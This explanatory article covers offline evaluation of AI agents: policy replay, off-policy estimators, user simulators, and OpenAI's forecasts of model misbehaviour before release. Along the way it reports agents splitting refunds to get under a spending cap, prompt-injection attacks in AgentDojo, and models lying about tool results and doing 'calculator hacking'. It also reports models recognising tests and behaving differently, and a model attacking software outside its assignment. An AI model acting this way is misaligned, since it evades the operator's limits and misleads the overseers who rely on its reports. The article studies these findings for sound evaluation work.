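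If the old rules permitted every refund, the recorded totals are never lower than the recomputed ones, so using them can only make a new cap look stricter than it is. When the shop relaxes a cap, recorded totals make the new cap look more lenient than it is. Suppose the shop has a $300 cap and wants to try $370. The log shows a total of $270 before both the third and the fourth refund, because the gate denied the third. With these totals, the new cap permits both, and the customer receives $385, which is more than the cap allows. The recomputed total before the fourth refund is $360, so the gate denies that refund.

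A replay can't calculate the exact effect of a rule that defers actions instead of denying them. If the cap sends the $90 refund to a manager and she approves it, the next refund, for $25, will go to her too. If she refuses, the $25 refund will go through without her. The log doesn't contain her answer because nobody asked her under the old rules, so the replay should report a range, in this case one or two deferred refunds.

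### Other rules with a memory

Other rules work like spending caps. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for running agents in which some permissions allow only a limited number of uses, and a person's approval to send certain sensitive data covers a single delivery. Suppose an agent sent a file with such an approval and then tried to send it again. If the new rules deny the first attempt, the approval is still available for the second, but a replay that uses the recorded state will treat it as already used.

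Other rules depend on where information came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that keeps a graph of influences much like Cordon's lineage graph. In the paper's main example, an agent reads a supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction, reads an internal file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. The gate blocks the email because it depends on both an untrusted source and a sensitive one.

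Suppose the company wants to test a rule that denies the agent access to the internal file. The replay can remove the file from the graph, so the graph correctly shows the email no longer depending on anything sensitive. But the agent had read the file when it wrote the stored email, so the text may still contain the secret and is not valid evidence of what the agent would write under the new rule. Replay has the same limitation when testing the refund cap. After the gate denies $90, the agent might offer the customer $30, which would just fit under the cap, but replaying stored intents can't show this.

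The shop also has to decide who supplies the history. AWS explains that conditions in the rules on Amazon's platform can refer to the arguments of the tool call and to the token that identifies the caller. A refund call contains the amount but would not normally contain the customer's total for the month. The shop's own program, not the agent, should look up the total and add it to the call, because a wrong total from the agent could let a refund exceed the cap. According to AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, AWS has since introduced limits on the rate of calls and rules about sequences of actions, which are written in a new language called Dogwood. Anyone who tests such a rule on recorded calls has to check whether the recorded sequence could still have happened under it.

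### Replaying 241 denied writes

*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026; latest version November 2026) used policy replay to check whether a strict gate had blocked agents over trivial details. The agents worked on tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, banking, travel and messaging services. In many runs, the data they read contained text from an attacker. The gate permitted a write only if it matched one in the benchmark's solution to the task, including details such as the recipient or the date. Liu tested two implementations of this rule.

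Agents completed fewer tasks under the strict rule. In the second of two experiments, when no attacker interfered, they completed 68 of 69 tasks without the gate, 60 of 68 with one implementation of it and 59 of 67 with the other. Many of the denied writes in the first experiment differed from the benchmark's solution only in a date or time, a title, a city or the name of a channel. It seemed possible that the gate was rejecting correct actions because the agent had written a date in a different format.

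The replay covered 655 recorded runs with 3,299 calls, including 241 writes that the gate had denied. Liu tried three relaxed versions of the rule. The first accepted different formats for dates and times. The second also accepted different spellings of city names. The third accepted the different date and time formats and ignored capital letters and surrounding spaces in the names of people and accounts. None of the three versions changed any verdicts.

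This is good evidence that the configured differences in format didn't cause these denials. In 219 of the 241 cases, the write differed from the benchmark's solution in substance, and in another 15 the solution didn't use that tool at all. Six cases were unclear. Only one write was equivalent to the solution's, and it differed in a field that the tool ignores. A write that differs in substance can still be right, because the benchmark's solution is only one acceptable way to do the task. For example, a user may be just as happy with another title for a meeting.

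The result also doesn't show that the relaxed rules are safe. In a separate check, Liu found that ignoring capital letters can make the gate accept a message to someone other than the intended recipient. No denied write in the log had this problem, so the replay produced zero flips, and an operator who looked only at that number would have seen no reason to reject the rule.

To measure what the gate had prevented, Liu also replayed the log with a rule that approved everything, and ran the approved writes on copies of the simulated services. Liu does not recommend using that rule in practice. Liu used two methods. Static replay runs each denied write separately, in the state that the log recorded just before it. First-divergence replay follows each run until the new rule's verdict differs from the recorded one, runs that one write, and stops.

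| | Static replay | First-divergence replay |
|---|---|---|
| Writes executed | 241 | 110 |
| Attacker's goal reached | 5 | 4 |
| Tool errors | 3 | 0 |

The numbers differ because some runs contained several denied writes. The 241 denials occurred in 110 runs, so 131 followed an earlier denial in the same run. Static replay includes these later writes, but first-divergence replay leaves them out. The first denied write of each run starts from the same state under both methods, so the fifth attacker's goal and the three tool errors must come from the later writes.

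Those later writes have the same problem as the shop's $25 refund. The agent proposed them in a state that reflected the gate's earlier block. Under a rule that approved everything, the earlier write would have gone through, and the agent might never have proposed the later one. For example, if an agent retries a blocked action, static replay counts both attempts, although the second would probably not have happened if the first had succeeded.

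Static replay is suitable for finding out which kinds of write a rule stops and how harmful each would be in its recorded state. First-divergence replay is more reliable for counting the runs a new rule would affect, because every write it tests starts from a state that the new rule would also have produced. For the shop's cap, it would report the denied $90 refund and leave the $25 one untested. It misses anything that happens later in the run, so the four attacks it found aren't an upper limit. The five found by static replay aren't one either, because an agent whose write succeeded might have gone on to do something that isn't in the log.

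Liu, the paper's only author, describes the replay as exploratory. Liu finalized the relaxed rules and the categories for the denied writes after looking at the data, so they may fit these runs better than others. The same tasks also recur with different models and with both implementations of the gate, so the 241 denials are not fully independent evidence. All four attacks in the first-divergence replay came from the first experiment and used the same method, in which the attacker's text presented the attacker's goal as an unfinished part of the user's task.

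## What a record cannot show once a decision changes

Every reply in the log is a response to an action that the agent took. If a new rule or a new model changes one of those actions, the replies logged after it don't show the shop how the changed run would have continued. Policy replay can show which refunds a new rule would have stopped, but not what would have happened next.

Suppose the shop is thinking of lowering its limit for automatic refunds from $500 to $100. One stored run contains a $180 refund for a broken blender, followed by an email telling the customer that the money is on its way. Under the new limit, the gate denies the refund. The agent might then respond in several ways:

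- It apologises and says it can't help. The shop keeps the $180 but may lose the customer.
- It passes the ticket to a manager, who probably pays. The shop saves nothing and the manager loses ten minutes.
- It splits the refund into two of $90, each within the limit. The shop pays the full amount and nobody has checked it.

The replay shows one denial and $180 withheld in each of the three cases. If 300 of a month's refunds exceed $100, the shop learns that the new limit would affect 300 refunds, but not whether it would save any money. An agent can also split a refund without bad intent. If it has instructions to settle complaints and gets an error message stating the limit, two smaller refunds may be the obvious solution.

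### Messages that answer someone else

The customer would also have behaved differently. In shadow mode this problem begins with the first reply, because the customer sees only the clerk's emails and all her later messages respond to those. Suppose the agent asks the kettle's buyer whether she would like a new kettle, while the clerk offers her a spare lid. She replies, "Yes please, send it." If the shop feeds this message to the agent, the agent will try to send a kettle she never asked for.

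*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often borrowed user messages change whether a model passes or fails. Its benchmark tests whether a model keeps track of a user's changing requirements, with a language model playing the user. The researchers chose scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, then gave the failing model the user messages from the passing model's conversation. It now passed in 45.8% of cases. When the passing model received the messages from the failing model's conversation, 54.2% of its passes became failures. Only 3.6% of verdicts changed when a model received the user messages from its own earlier conversation. The percentages would be lower across all scenarios, because the test used only those on which the two models disagreed. The average pass rate hardly differed, at 35.0% with reused messages and 36.5% with a simulated user who reacted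 to the model.

Some researchers openly accept this limit. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replays conversations to find out how a model's own earlier replies affect its final answer, and defines that effect only for the recorded user messages. This definition is reasonable for studying a model's memory, but a shop that wants to know whether customers will be satisfied needs to know how they would respond to different replies.

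### Reweighting the record

Statisticians call the general problem off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how one way of choosing actions would perform from records of another. ("Policy" here means the agent's whole way of choosing, not the written rules in a policy gate.) The classic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to the recorded runs that the new agent would have been more likely to produce:

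$$\hat{J} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{j=1}^{L_i} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(c_{ij} \mid h_{ij})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(c_{ij} \mid h_{ij})}.$$

$n$ is the number of recorded runs and $R_i$ is the score of run $i$, for example 1 if it settled the complaint and 0 if it didn't. Run $i$ has $L_i$ actions, counting both messages to the customer and tool calls. The $j$-th action is $c_{ij}$, and $h_{ij}$ is everything the agent had seen before choosing it. $\pi_{\text{old}}(c_{ij} \mid h_{ij})$ is the probability that the old agent takes this action after this history, and $\pi_{\text{new}}(c_{ij} \mid h_{ij})$ is the same probability for the new agent. Multiplying the ratios for all the actions gives the run's weight $w_i$, and $\hat{J}$ is the estimate of the new agent's average score.

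The formula doesn't require the probabilities of the tools' and the customer's responses. After the same history and the same action, these are the same for both agents, so they cancel.

The method works well when each ticket involves one decision. Suppose an earlier live agent chose partly at random between two answers to complaints about cracked lids, giving a refund 80% of the time and sending a new lid 20% of the time. In 100 tickets, 60 of the 80 refunds and 18 of the 20 new lids settled the complaint, or 78% overall. A new agent would give refunds 40% of the time and send new lids 60% of the time. Each refund gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each new lid gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The estimated share of complaints the new agent would settle is (60 × 0.5 + 18 × 3)/100, or 84%.

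Over many steps the weights can become extremely large or small. In a 20-step run, the weight is about a million if the new agent is twice as likely as the old one to take each action, and about a millionth if it is half as likely. The estimate for a whole month can then depend on a single ticket. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the squared error can grow as fast as $2^H$ for a run of $H$ steps. Dividing by the sum of the weights, a common remedy, doesn't remove the problem. Another remedy scores each step separately and multiplies only the ratios up to that step. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) that this doesn't always reduce the variance.

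Tests on language-model agents support the theory. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, used four benchmarks, including web shopping and household tasks in text form. They made progressively worse versions of an agent by replacing more of its actions with random ones, then tried to rank the versions using another model's records. The weights of whole runs spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. On a scale where 1 is the correct ranking and −1 the exact reverse, importance sampling averaged −0.61. Most of the six comparisons had only five versions to rank, so the individual scores are noisy. But the method also had the advantage of the old model's exact probabilities, which users of commercial models often can't obtain.

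### Keeping only the decisions that match

A simpler method avoids weights. Li, Chu and colleagues developed it at Yahoo!, where software chose the main news story for each visitor to the front page, and described it in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010). For every recorded visit, they checked which article the new software would have shown. If it was the article the visitor had seen, they kept the visit and noted whether the visitor had clicked. Otherwise they discarded the visit.

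This gives a fair estimate only if the original articles were chosen at random. Yahoo! therefore showed randomly chosen articles to a small group of visitors. With $K$ articles available, each visit has a $1/K$ chance of matching the new software's choice, whoever the visitor is, so the kept visits are a random sample of all visits. Suppose the old software had shown the football story only to football fans. New software that shows it to everyone would match only on visits by fans, and its estimated click rate would be far too high.

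The group produced about 40 million visits in ten days, with about 20 articles available at any time, so roughly two million visits would match. The estimated daily click rates were very close to those of a system serving real visitors over the same days. The method was also reliable for comparing learning systems, although unrecorded business rules, such as showing a certain article at a certain hour, distorted the absolute rates.

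The shop can't easily copy this, because random refunds cost money and treat customers arbitrarily, while random articles just annoy a few readers. The agent could choose at random without harm in a shadow run, where its writes are simulated. But the outcomes would be simulated too, so the shop would learn only how the simulator responds to unusual actions.

Each Yahoo! visit also involved only one choice, and the method treats visits as independent. An agent's run, however, matches only if every step matches. If the two agents agree on each step with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, they agree on all $L$ steps of a run with probability $p^L$.

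| Agreement per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |

If each step has a 90% chance of matching the record, about 12% of 20-step runs match throughout, but only 0.5% of 50-step runs do. If the shop kept only full matches, it would have about 60 of 12,000 50-step runs left. It would discard a smaller share of runs as short as the kettle ticket, which took five calls.

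In practice, agreement isn't equally likely on every ticket. Two agents may always agree on simple returns and rarely on complicated complaints. More runs then match than the table shows, but mostly on simple tickets. If the old agent always does the same thing in the same situation, a matching run gives both agents the same score, so the shop would have thrown away every ticket on which the new agent could have done better or worse.

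Looser matching keeps some runs usable. *Tokengeist* (2026), a study of which earlier text influences an agent's later output, regenerates each recorded tool call up to eight times and accepts the first version that is equivalent to the original, ignoring differences in argument order or wording. If none is equivalent, it keeps the recorded call and marks it as not the model's own. This keeps the stored tool results valid and suits the study's purpose. To judge a new agent, though, the shop would want to know how often the first attempt differed, and allowing eight attempts hides this.

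### Actions that nobody has tried

Reweighting and matching both fail completely if the new agent does something the old one never did. Suppose the shop gives its new agent a tool, `send_part`, for posting spare lids. The old agent had no such tool, so reweighting would have to divide by a probability of zero, and matching would find no recorded run that contains the action. Recording the old agent for another year wouldn't help. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about operational logs in general, that more runs from the old agent don't guarantee that the estimate approaches the right answer.

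*Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, shows how far a shop can still compare two agents on a single decision. If both agents would take the same untried action on a ticket, its unknown result cancels out of the comparison, so the shop can sometimes measure the difference between the agents without knowing how good either one is. Where the agents differ, the possible range of scores limits the uncertainty. For example, if every ticket scores between 0 and 1 and only the new agent would take the untried action of sending a part, on 5% of tickets, the missing data leave the difference between the agents uncertain by a range of 5 percentage points.

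That is useful for a rare new action on short tickets, but not for long runs. With 20 steps and 90% agreement at each step, the agents choose different actions at least once on 88% of tickets. If the old agent never takes the new agent's action at those points, the range is 88 percentage points wide. Li also warns against treating each step as a separate decision and giving it the run's final result, because an early action can change every later state. In 15 experiments with public tool-calling tasks, cautious error bounds never confirmed that a new selection method was better than the existing one, even where the difference was in principle measurable.

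### Getting the rest of the run from elsewhere

If the log doesn't contain the rest of the run, the shop can do without it or produce it another way. Each option replaces the missing data with an assumption.

**Scoring only the next step.** The shop gives the new agent the recorded history up to some point, asks for one action and grades it. OpenAI used this approach for single replies when forecasting how new models would behave. The approach assumes that a reviewer can judge an action without seeing its consequences, and that the recorded history resembles one the new agent would have produced. The second assumption often fails late in a run. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark that grades single turns against a correct history, warns that a model may pick up the style and order of calls from that history and score too well on later turns. In the TurnFlow study, models that were given another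 model's entire conversation and wrote only the final reply switched to the other model's verdict in more than 60% of the selected cases.

**Continuing in a simulator** assumes that simulated tools and customers respond as real ones would. Simulated tools have already caused problems here, and customers are harder to simulate. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and tested the same agent with 31 simulated customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing customers than with people. These models gave more details at once and complained less. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

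The people were also playing a role, so real customers with their own money at stake may differ even more. A first attempt to fix the problem with a more realistic prompt made some of the simulator's habits more human but lowered its overall score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing the model that played the customer could shift the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Tests with simulated customers also underestimated the agent's performance on difficult tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

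A simulator may still be good enough to compare agents. Liu, Xiong and colleagues built one by training a model on the old agent's records. The simulator ranked their agent versions far better than importance sampling did, averaging 0.82 on the same scale. They tested only the order of the versions, not whether the predicted scores were right. The shop could use such a ranking to choose which of three candidates to test further, but not to predict how many wrong refunds the winner would make.

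**Restoring a snapshot and continuing.** The shop rebuilds the data as they stood just before the changed decision and lets the new agent finish the ticket. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, did this with coding agents. Each run first went to the end with one model. Gonuguntla then rebuilt the state at the 30% and 70% points by repeating the recorded commands in a fresh container, and continued from each point once with a different model and once with the same one. The same-model reruns are needed to separate the effect of switching models from ordinary variation between runs. Restoring the state worked almost perfectly, with 99.99% of the repeated commands returning the same status code.

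After an early switch of model, about three-quarters of the runs differed from the record at the first action. Only 3% to 8% of the recorded steps still applied, compared with 27% to 74% when the same model continued. So assuming 90% agreement per step would be optimistic for these two models. Whether the agent solved the programming task changed in five of the runs with a switch and in none of the 359 without one.

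Gonuguntla also tested the shortcut of predicting each switched run from the second model's own recorded run on the same task. These predictions matched the real outcomes 97% to 100% of the time, but mainly because almost every run failed and the shortcut nearly always predicted failure. It was wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the real run was a success, missing three successes and predicting two that never happened. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and both models were small and solved at most 3% of the tasks. The results do show that a high agreement rate can hide errors when successes are rare.

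This method assumes that the shop can restore everything the agent will interact with. It can come close with a code container or an order database, but it cannot return the customer to the moment before she read the clerk's email. Even with a restored snapshot, the shop therefore needs a simulated customer as soon as the agent asks a question. The method is more convincing for tickets that the agent can finish without another message, like the one about the blender. For that ticket, the shop could set the new $100 limit, restore the order, and see whether the agent apologises, escalates or splits the refund. Stopping at the first changed verdict, as in the earlier replay of denied writes, would not show what the agent does next.

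In a small live experiment, real customers answer the agent's real messages, so the shop doesn't have to imagine either. The shop needs to assign tickets at random and run both agents over the same days, because live measurements vary a great deal over time, as Li, Chu and colleagues note. They also note that such tests take considerable engineering work and can harm users. For an agent with write access, that harm includes refunds to the wrong people. A small experiment involves few tickets, which limits the damage but also means it reveals little about rare mistakes.

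The shop can combine these methods, because the more demanding ones are needed only where the agents differ. It could score the next step on all its tickets, restore snapshots for the tickets where the new agent proposed a different write, and reserve live tests for an agent that has done well in both earlier tests.

### Why replay favours the current agent

The blog post *Shadow Replay Punishes the Model That Would Have Changed the Conversation*, from the same site as the advice on logging tool responses, describes a team that replayed a week of conversations through a new model. A judging model preferred the new replies only 47% of the time, although the vendor's tests had ranked the new model clearly higher. The post attributes this result to the replay. If the new model asks a better question in its first turn, the customer's recorded reply still answers the old model's question, so the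 new model appears to have misunderstood. This happens less often to candidates that more closely resemble the current model.

The mechanism is plausible, but a single unnamed team and a vendor's own ranking are weak evidence that the new model was better, and it may have been a little worse. The TurnFlow results are stronger evidence and suggest a broader bias than the post's title implies. Borrowed messages moved the verdict towards the original model whether the candidate was better or worse, so a replay can also make a bad candidate look as good as the current agent. Suppose the old agent asked for the order number before doing anything, and the customer supplied it. In the replay, the new agent gets the number without asking. After launch, it might guess and refund the wrong order. When the decision is about write access, this error is worse than an unfair rejection because it hides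 a failure that will cost the shop money.

Replay is still useful for testing single steps. The customer wrote her first message before either agent acted, so the new agent makes its first decision on each ticket in the same situation it would have faced live. If it proposes a refund of $640 on a $64 order, the shop can see the mistake without knowing how the customer would have replied. The post itself accepts replay for independent requests, such as sorting spam, and calls a longer replay whose first turn has changed "a one-turn evaluation with extra noise".

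Single steps are also cheap to test. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing a language model's answers costs little compared with having experts grade them. Ordinary code can catch some gross failures without an expert, by checking 12,000 first refunds for amounts above the order price, payments to a different card, or orders that belong to someone else. A clerk could then read a sample of the remaining tickets on which the two agents disagree.

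## How well shadow results predict live behaviour

Scoring an agent's next step is useful only if the agent would take much the same step after launch. To test this, a team must record a forecast before a release and compare it with the behaviour measured afterwards. Williams and colleagues ran an unusually direct test of this kind at OpenAI, mostly on chat models.

### How OpenAI made and checked its forecasts

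The new model wrote the next reply in a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations, and another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven of these concern content, such as harassment or help with a crime. Most of the others concern conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned or claiming to have finished a task. The share of replies the grader flagged was the forecast. After release, the same grader checked the model's real replies using the same instructions.

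The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight, from old data. But they registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts before release, then replaced them six weeks later because they had improved the simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the day after they replaced the forecasts, so the final forecasts were made after the launch but without knowledge of the outcome.

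### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%). OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of conversations in which earlier models had failed, did so in 7 (54%). Three of their six misses were for extremist content, where they had found no failures in any model and so couldn't predict a direction. Without those three cases, the simulation would have been right in nine out of ten and the usual tests in seven out of ten, so the lead would have been smaller, and ten cases is a small sample.

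Predicting the actual rate is harder. The following forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies, include some of the best and worst:

| Behaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
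| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast would have been a valuable warning, because lies about tools tripled with the new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across the three releases was off by a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, the forecast would be about 7 or 15. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, but even a crude forecast would correlate well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way.

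A better test is whether the simulation beats the simplest possible forecast, that every rate will stay as it was for the previous model. The researchers had registered this comparison in advance, with the scoring rule

$$\text{loss}(p) = -\frac{1}{N}\left[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right].$$

Here $N$ is the number of real replies checked, $K$ the number flagged, and $p$ the forecast rate. The loss is high when the real count is unlikely under the forecast. The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher because its poor forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its good forecast for lies about tools. An earlier version of the analysis put the simulation slightly ahead, but that changed when the researchers corrected a mistyped rate.

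Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it matters most. It came closer than the no-change forecast on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with three of the other nine. But they could identify those 11 only from the results, which nobody has before a launch, and the no-change forecast is certain to be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 on each of them. The shop can't use the no-change forecast for its first agent anyway, because it has no earlier agent's error rate to carry over.

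The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was about 21 times too low. It predicted a steep fall from the previous model's rate, but the rate tripled.

Calculator hacking is also the study's best example of a newly discovered problem. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that release, their automated search for new misbehaviour found it. OpenAI could therefore have known about it before launch. This result is encouraging, but one fairly common behaviour is weak evidence of how many others such a search would miss. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than about once in 200,000 messages.

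The shop can use such results to decide how much to trust its own numbers. If it estimates four wrong refunds a day from a shadow run, the true number would be about three or about six with an error like the study's median, but could be 84 with an error like the one for calculator hacking. Refund mistakes may be easier or harder to forecast than lies in a chat, but one accurate forecast doesn't guarantee that the next will be accurate.

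### Why the largest errors came from the test environment

A forecast can be wrong because users bring different requests to the new model, or because the test environment differs from the real one. To separate these causes, the researchers ran a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 rewrote replies in its own real conversations. If $r_{\text{old}}$ is the rate when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations (the forecast), $r_{\text{new}}$ the rate when it continues its own, and $r_{\text{live}}$ the real rate, then

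$$\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{live}}} = \frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{live}}}.$$

The first factor on the right compares two simulations with the same model and environment, so it measures the effect of using old conversations. The second compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of conversation, so it measures the effect of the environment. If old conversations double the rate and the environment halves it, the two effects cancel and the forecast is exactly right by luck.

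Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the test and ChatGPT used different software to get replies from the model, an ordinary engineering problem they have since fixed. Tools that depend on changing outside data are harder to reproduce. Calculator hacking requires a working browser tool, so a poorly matched environment could easily suppress it, though the study doesn't trace the exact cause.

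This is good news for OpenAI, since software is easier to fix than a change in what users ask for. It is less reassuring for the shop, because its support agent uses a tool at almost every step, while many ChatGPT replies need none. The payment provider's side of each refund is also simulated.

OpenAI could split the error this way only after the launch, when it had real conversations with the new model. But a developer can check the environment before a launch by simulating a model that is already live. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), that model's safety report, describes such a check on GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misconduct, and several of the misconduct errors were too large to be due to chance. Once its first agent is live, the shop could do the same by also running that agent in shadow mode and comparing its live and shadow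 error rates.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also switched from comparing simulated rates directly with live ones to comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that distortions affecting both cancel out. If the shop's simulator misses half of all double refunds, it will understate them for both agents but still show correctly that one makes three times as many as the other. The distortions don't cancel out if they affect the agents differently, for instance because only the new one checks its refunds afterwards.

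Using old conversations had a smaller but still noticeable effect. While a single model was in use, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week than it differed between that model and the next. This suggests using the most recent conversations available, although OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation. In another experiment, the researchers started from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the simulation still picked the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The shop could therefore still use tickets from two years ago if it had no recent ones.

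### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. A model may behave differently if it thinks someone is grading it, and the test then measures the wrong behaviour. A shadow run should be less prone to this problem because its inputs are real.

In the first of several measures of evaluation awareness, Williams and colleagues gave complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs in every group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It could usually recognise the tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. OpenAI reports that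 the copy labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

A model that recognises a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for metagaming, or thoughts about how the work will be graded or monitored. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of runs in two groups of tests for misconduct. On this and the other measures, results for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

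These results make sense for chat, where everything the model reads comes from a real conversation and the simulation ends with its reply, so there is little that could reveal the simulation. In a shadow run, the agent also reads the simulator's replies, and it could notice something odd in any of them.

### Whether a shadow agent would notice

The best evidence comes from simulations of Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one that used 54,218 tasks from the company's own staff, with a language model simulating the tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original, real runs of those tasks. Both models may have noticed the simulation fairly often, but the comparison is uncertain because several models produced the original runs and Astra may also mention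 tests more often in real work. A better comparison would use real and simulated runs by the same model.

Other measurements in the same report suggest that the simulation was more realistic. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI considers this figure more informative than the 9.6%, and adds that metagaming was almost equally common in real and simulated runs. However, GPT-5.6 Sol only read finished runs, while an agent at work can test its surroundings, for instance by repeating a lookup to see if the answer changes.

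In the simulation's main result, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misconduct than GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluation awareness didn't explain the difference, which was 57% when OpenAI left out every task on which either model had shown awareness of a test. However, that analysis can only exclude awareness that a model put into words. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, notes that Astra verbalises less than its predecessors, so its true rate of awareness may be higher than measured.

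It is also unclear which way awareness of a test would bias a shadow run. An agent that suspects a test may behave more carefully than usual, or it may take risks because it thinks nothing is real. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose results appear in the Astra report, gave Astra difficult hacking tasks with entirely simulated tools. Astra attacked software projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly. In its reasoning, it often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified a flaw in the simulation. If Astra attacked only because it knew the targets were fake, these runs are weak evidence of what it would do to real ones. But a model can be wrong about this, as Claude was when it took real companies for part of a simulation. The institute hasn't yet established how much the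 suspicion influenced Astra.

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, was more sceptical of the results from its own artificial scenarios. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of runs at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one, so Apollo regards the low rates of misbehaviour it measured as weak evidence of how Astra would otherwise behave.

A support agent could find many clues that the shop's shadow run isn't live. The invented refund number SIM-7714-2 is an obvious one. The simulator should instead return a number in the payment provider's usual format and put the "SIM" label only in the log. Other clues are harder to remove, such as a payment system that never rejects a refund or an inbox where nobody answers the agent's emails.

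To measure whether such clues matter, the shop could run the same 500 tickets twice, once with realistic refund numbers and once with numbers that begin with "SIM", and compare what the agent does after its first refund. If the agent issues fewer duplicate refunds when the numbers look fake, its good behaviour in the shadow run may partly depend on detecting the test. The shop would need to run each version several times to rule out chance. Finding no difference would suggest that this clue doesn't matter, but other clues still might.

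### Evidence from agents in real use

The chat forecasts can't show how a business agent will behave. They cover one reply at a time. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement, but whether a refund is correct may depend on what the customer says next. They also left out conversations with attached files and all traffic from business accounts and from other companies' software, which is where a support agent would normally run. Each new model in the study replaced a similar one and served much the same users, whereas the shop would be replacing clerks with an agent. The researchers warn against assuming that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do.

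The measurements also have a weakness, because OpenAI developed the models, the simulation and the grader. Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it can't reveal mistakes that the grader makes both times. If the grader misses half of all lies about tools, the forecast may match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high. This matters less for the refund errors that the shop can check with ordinary code instead of a model.

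For agents, OpenAI has published two comparisons of test results with real use. In the first, GPT-5.4 repeated the last turn of its own Codex runs with simulated tools. The rates of misconduct were similar to those in the real runs, with differences that OpenAI described as "just about, within error bars". Because the same model produced both sets of runs, the comparison tests the simulated environment but not a forecast of how a new model would behave.

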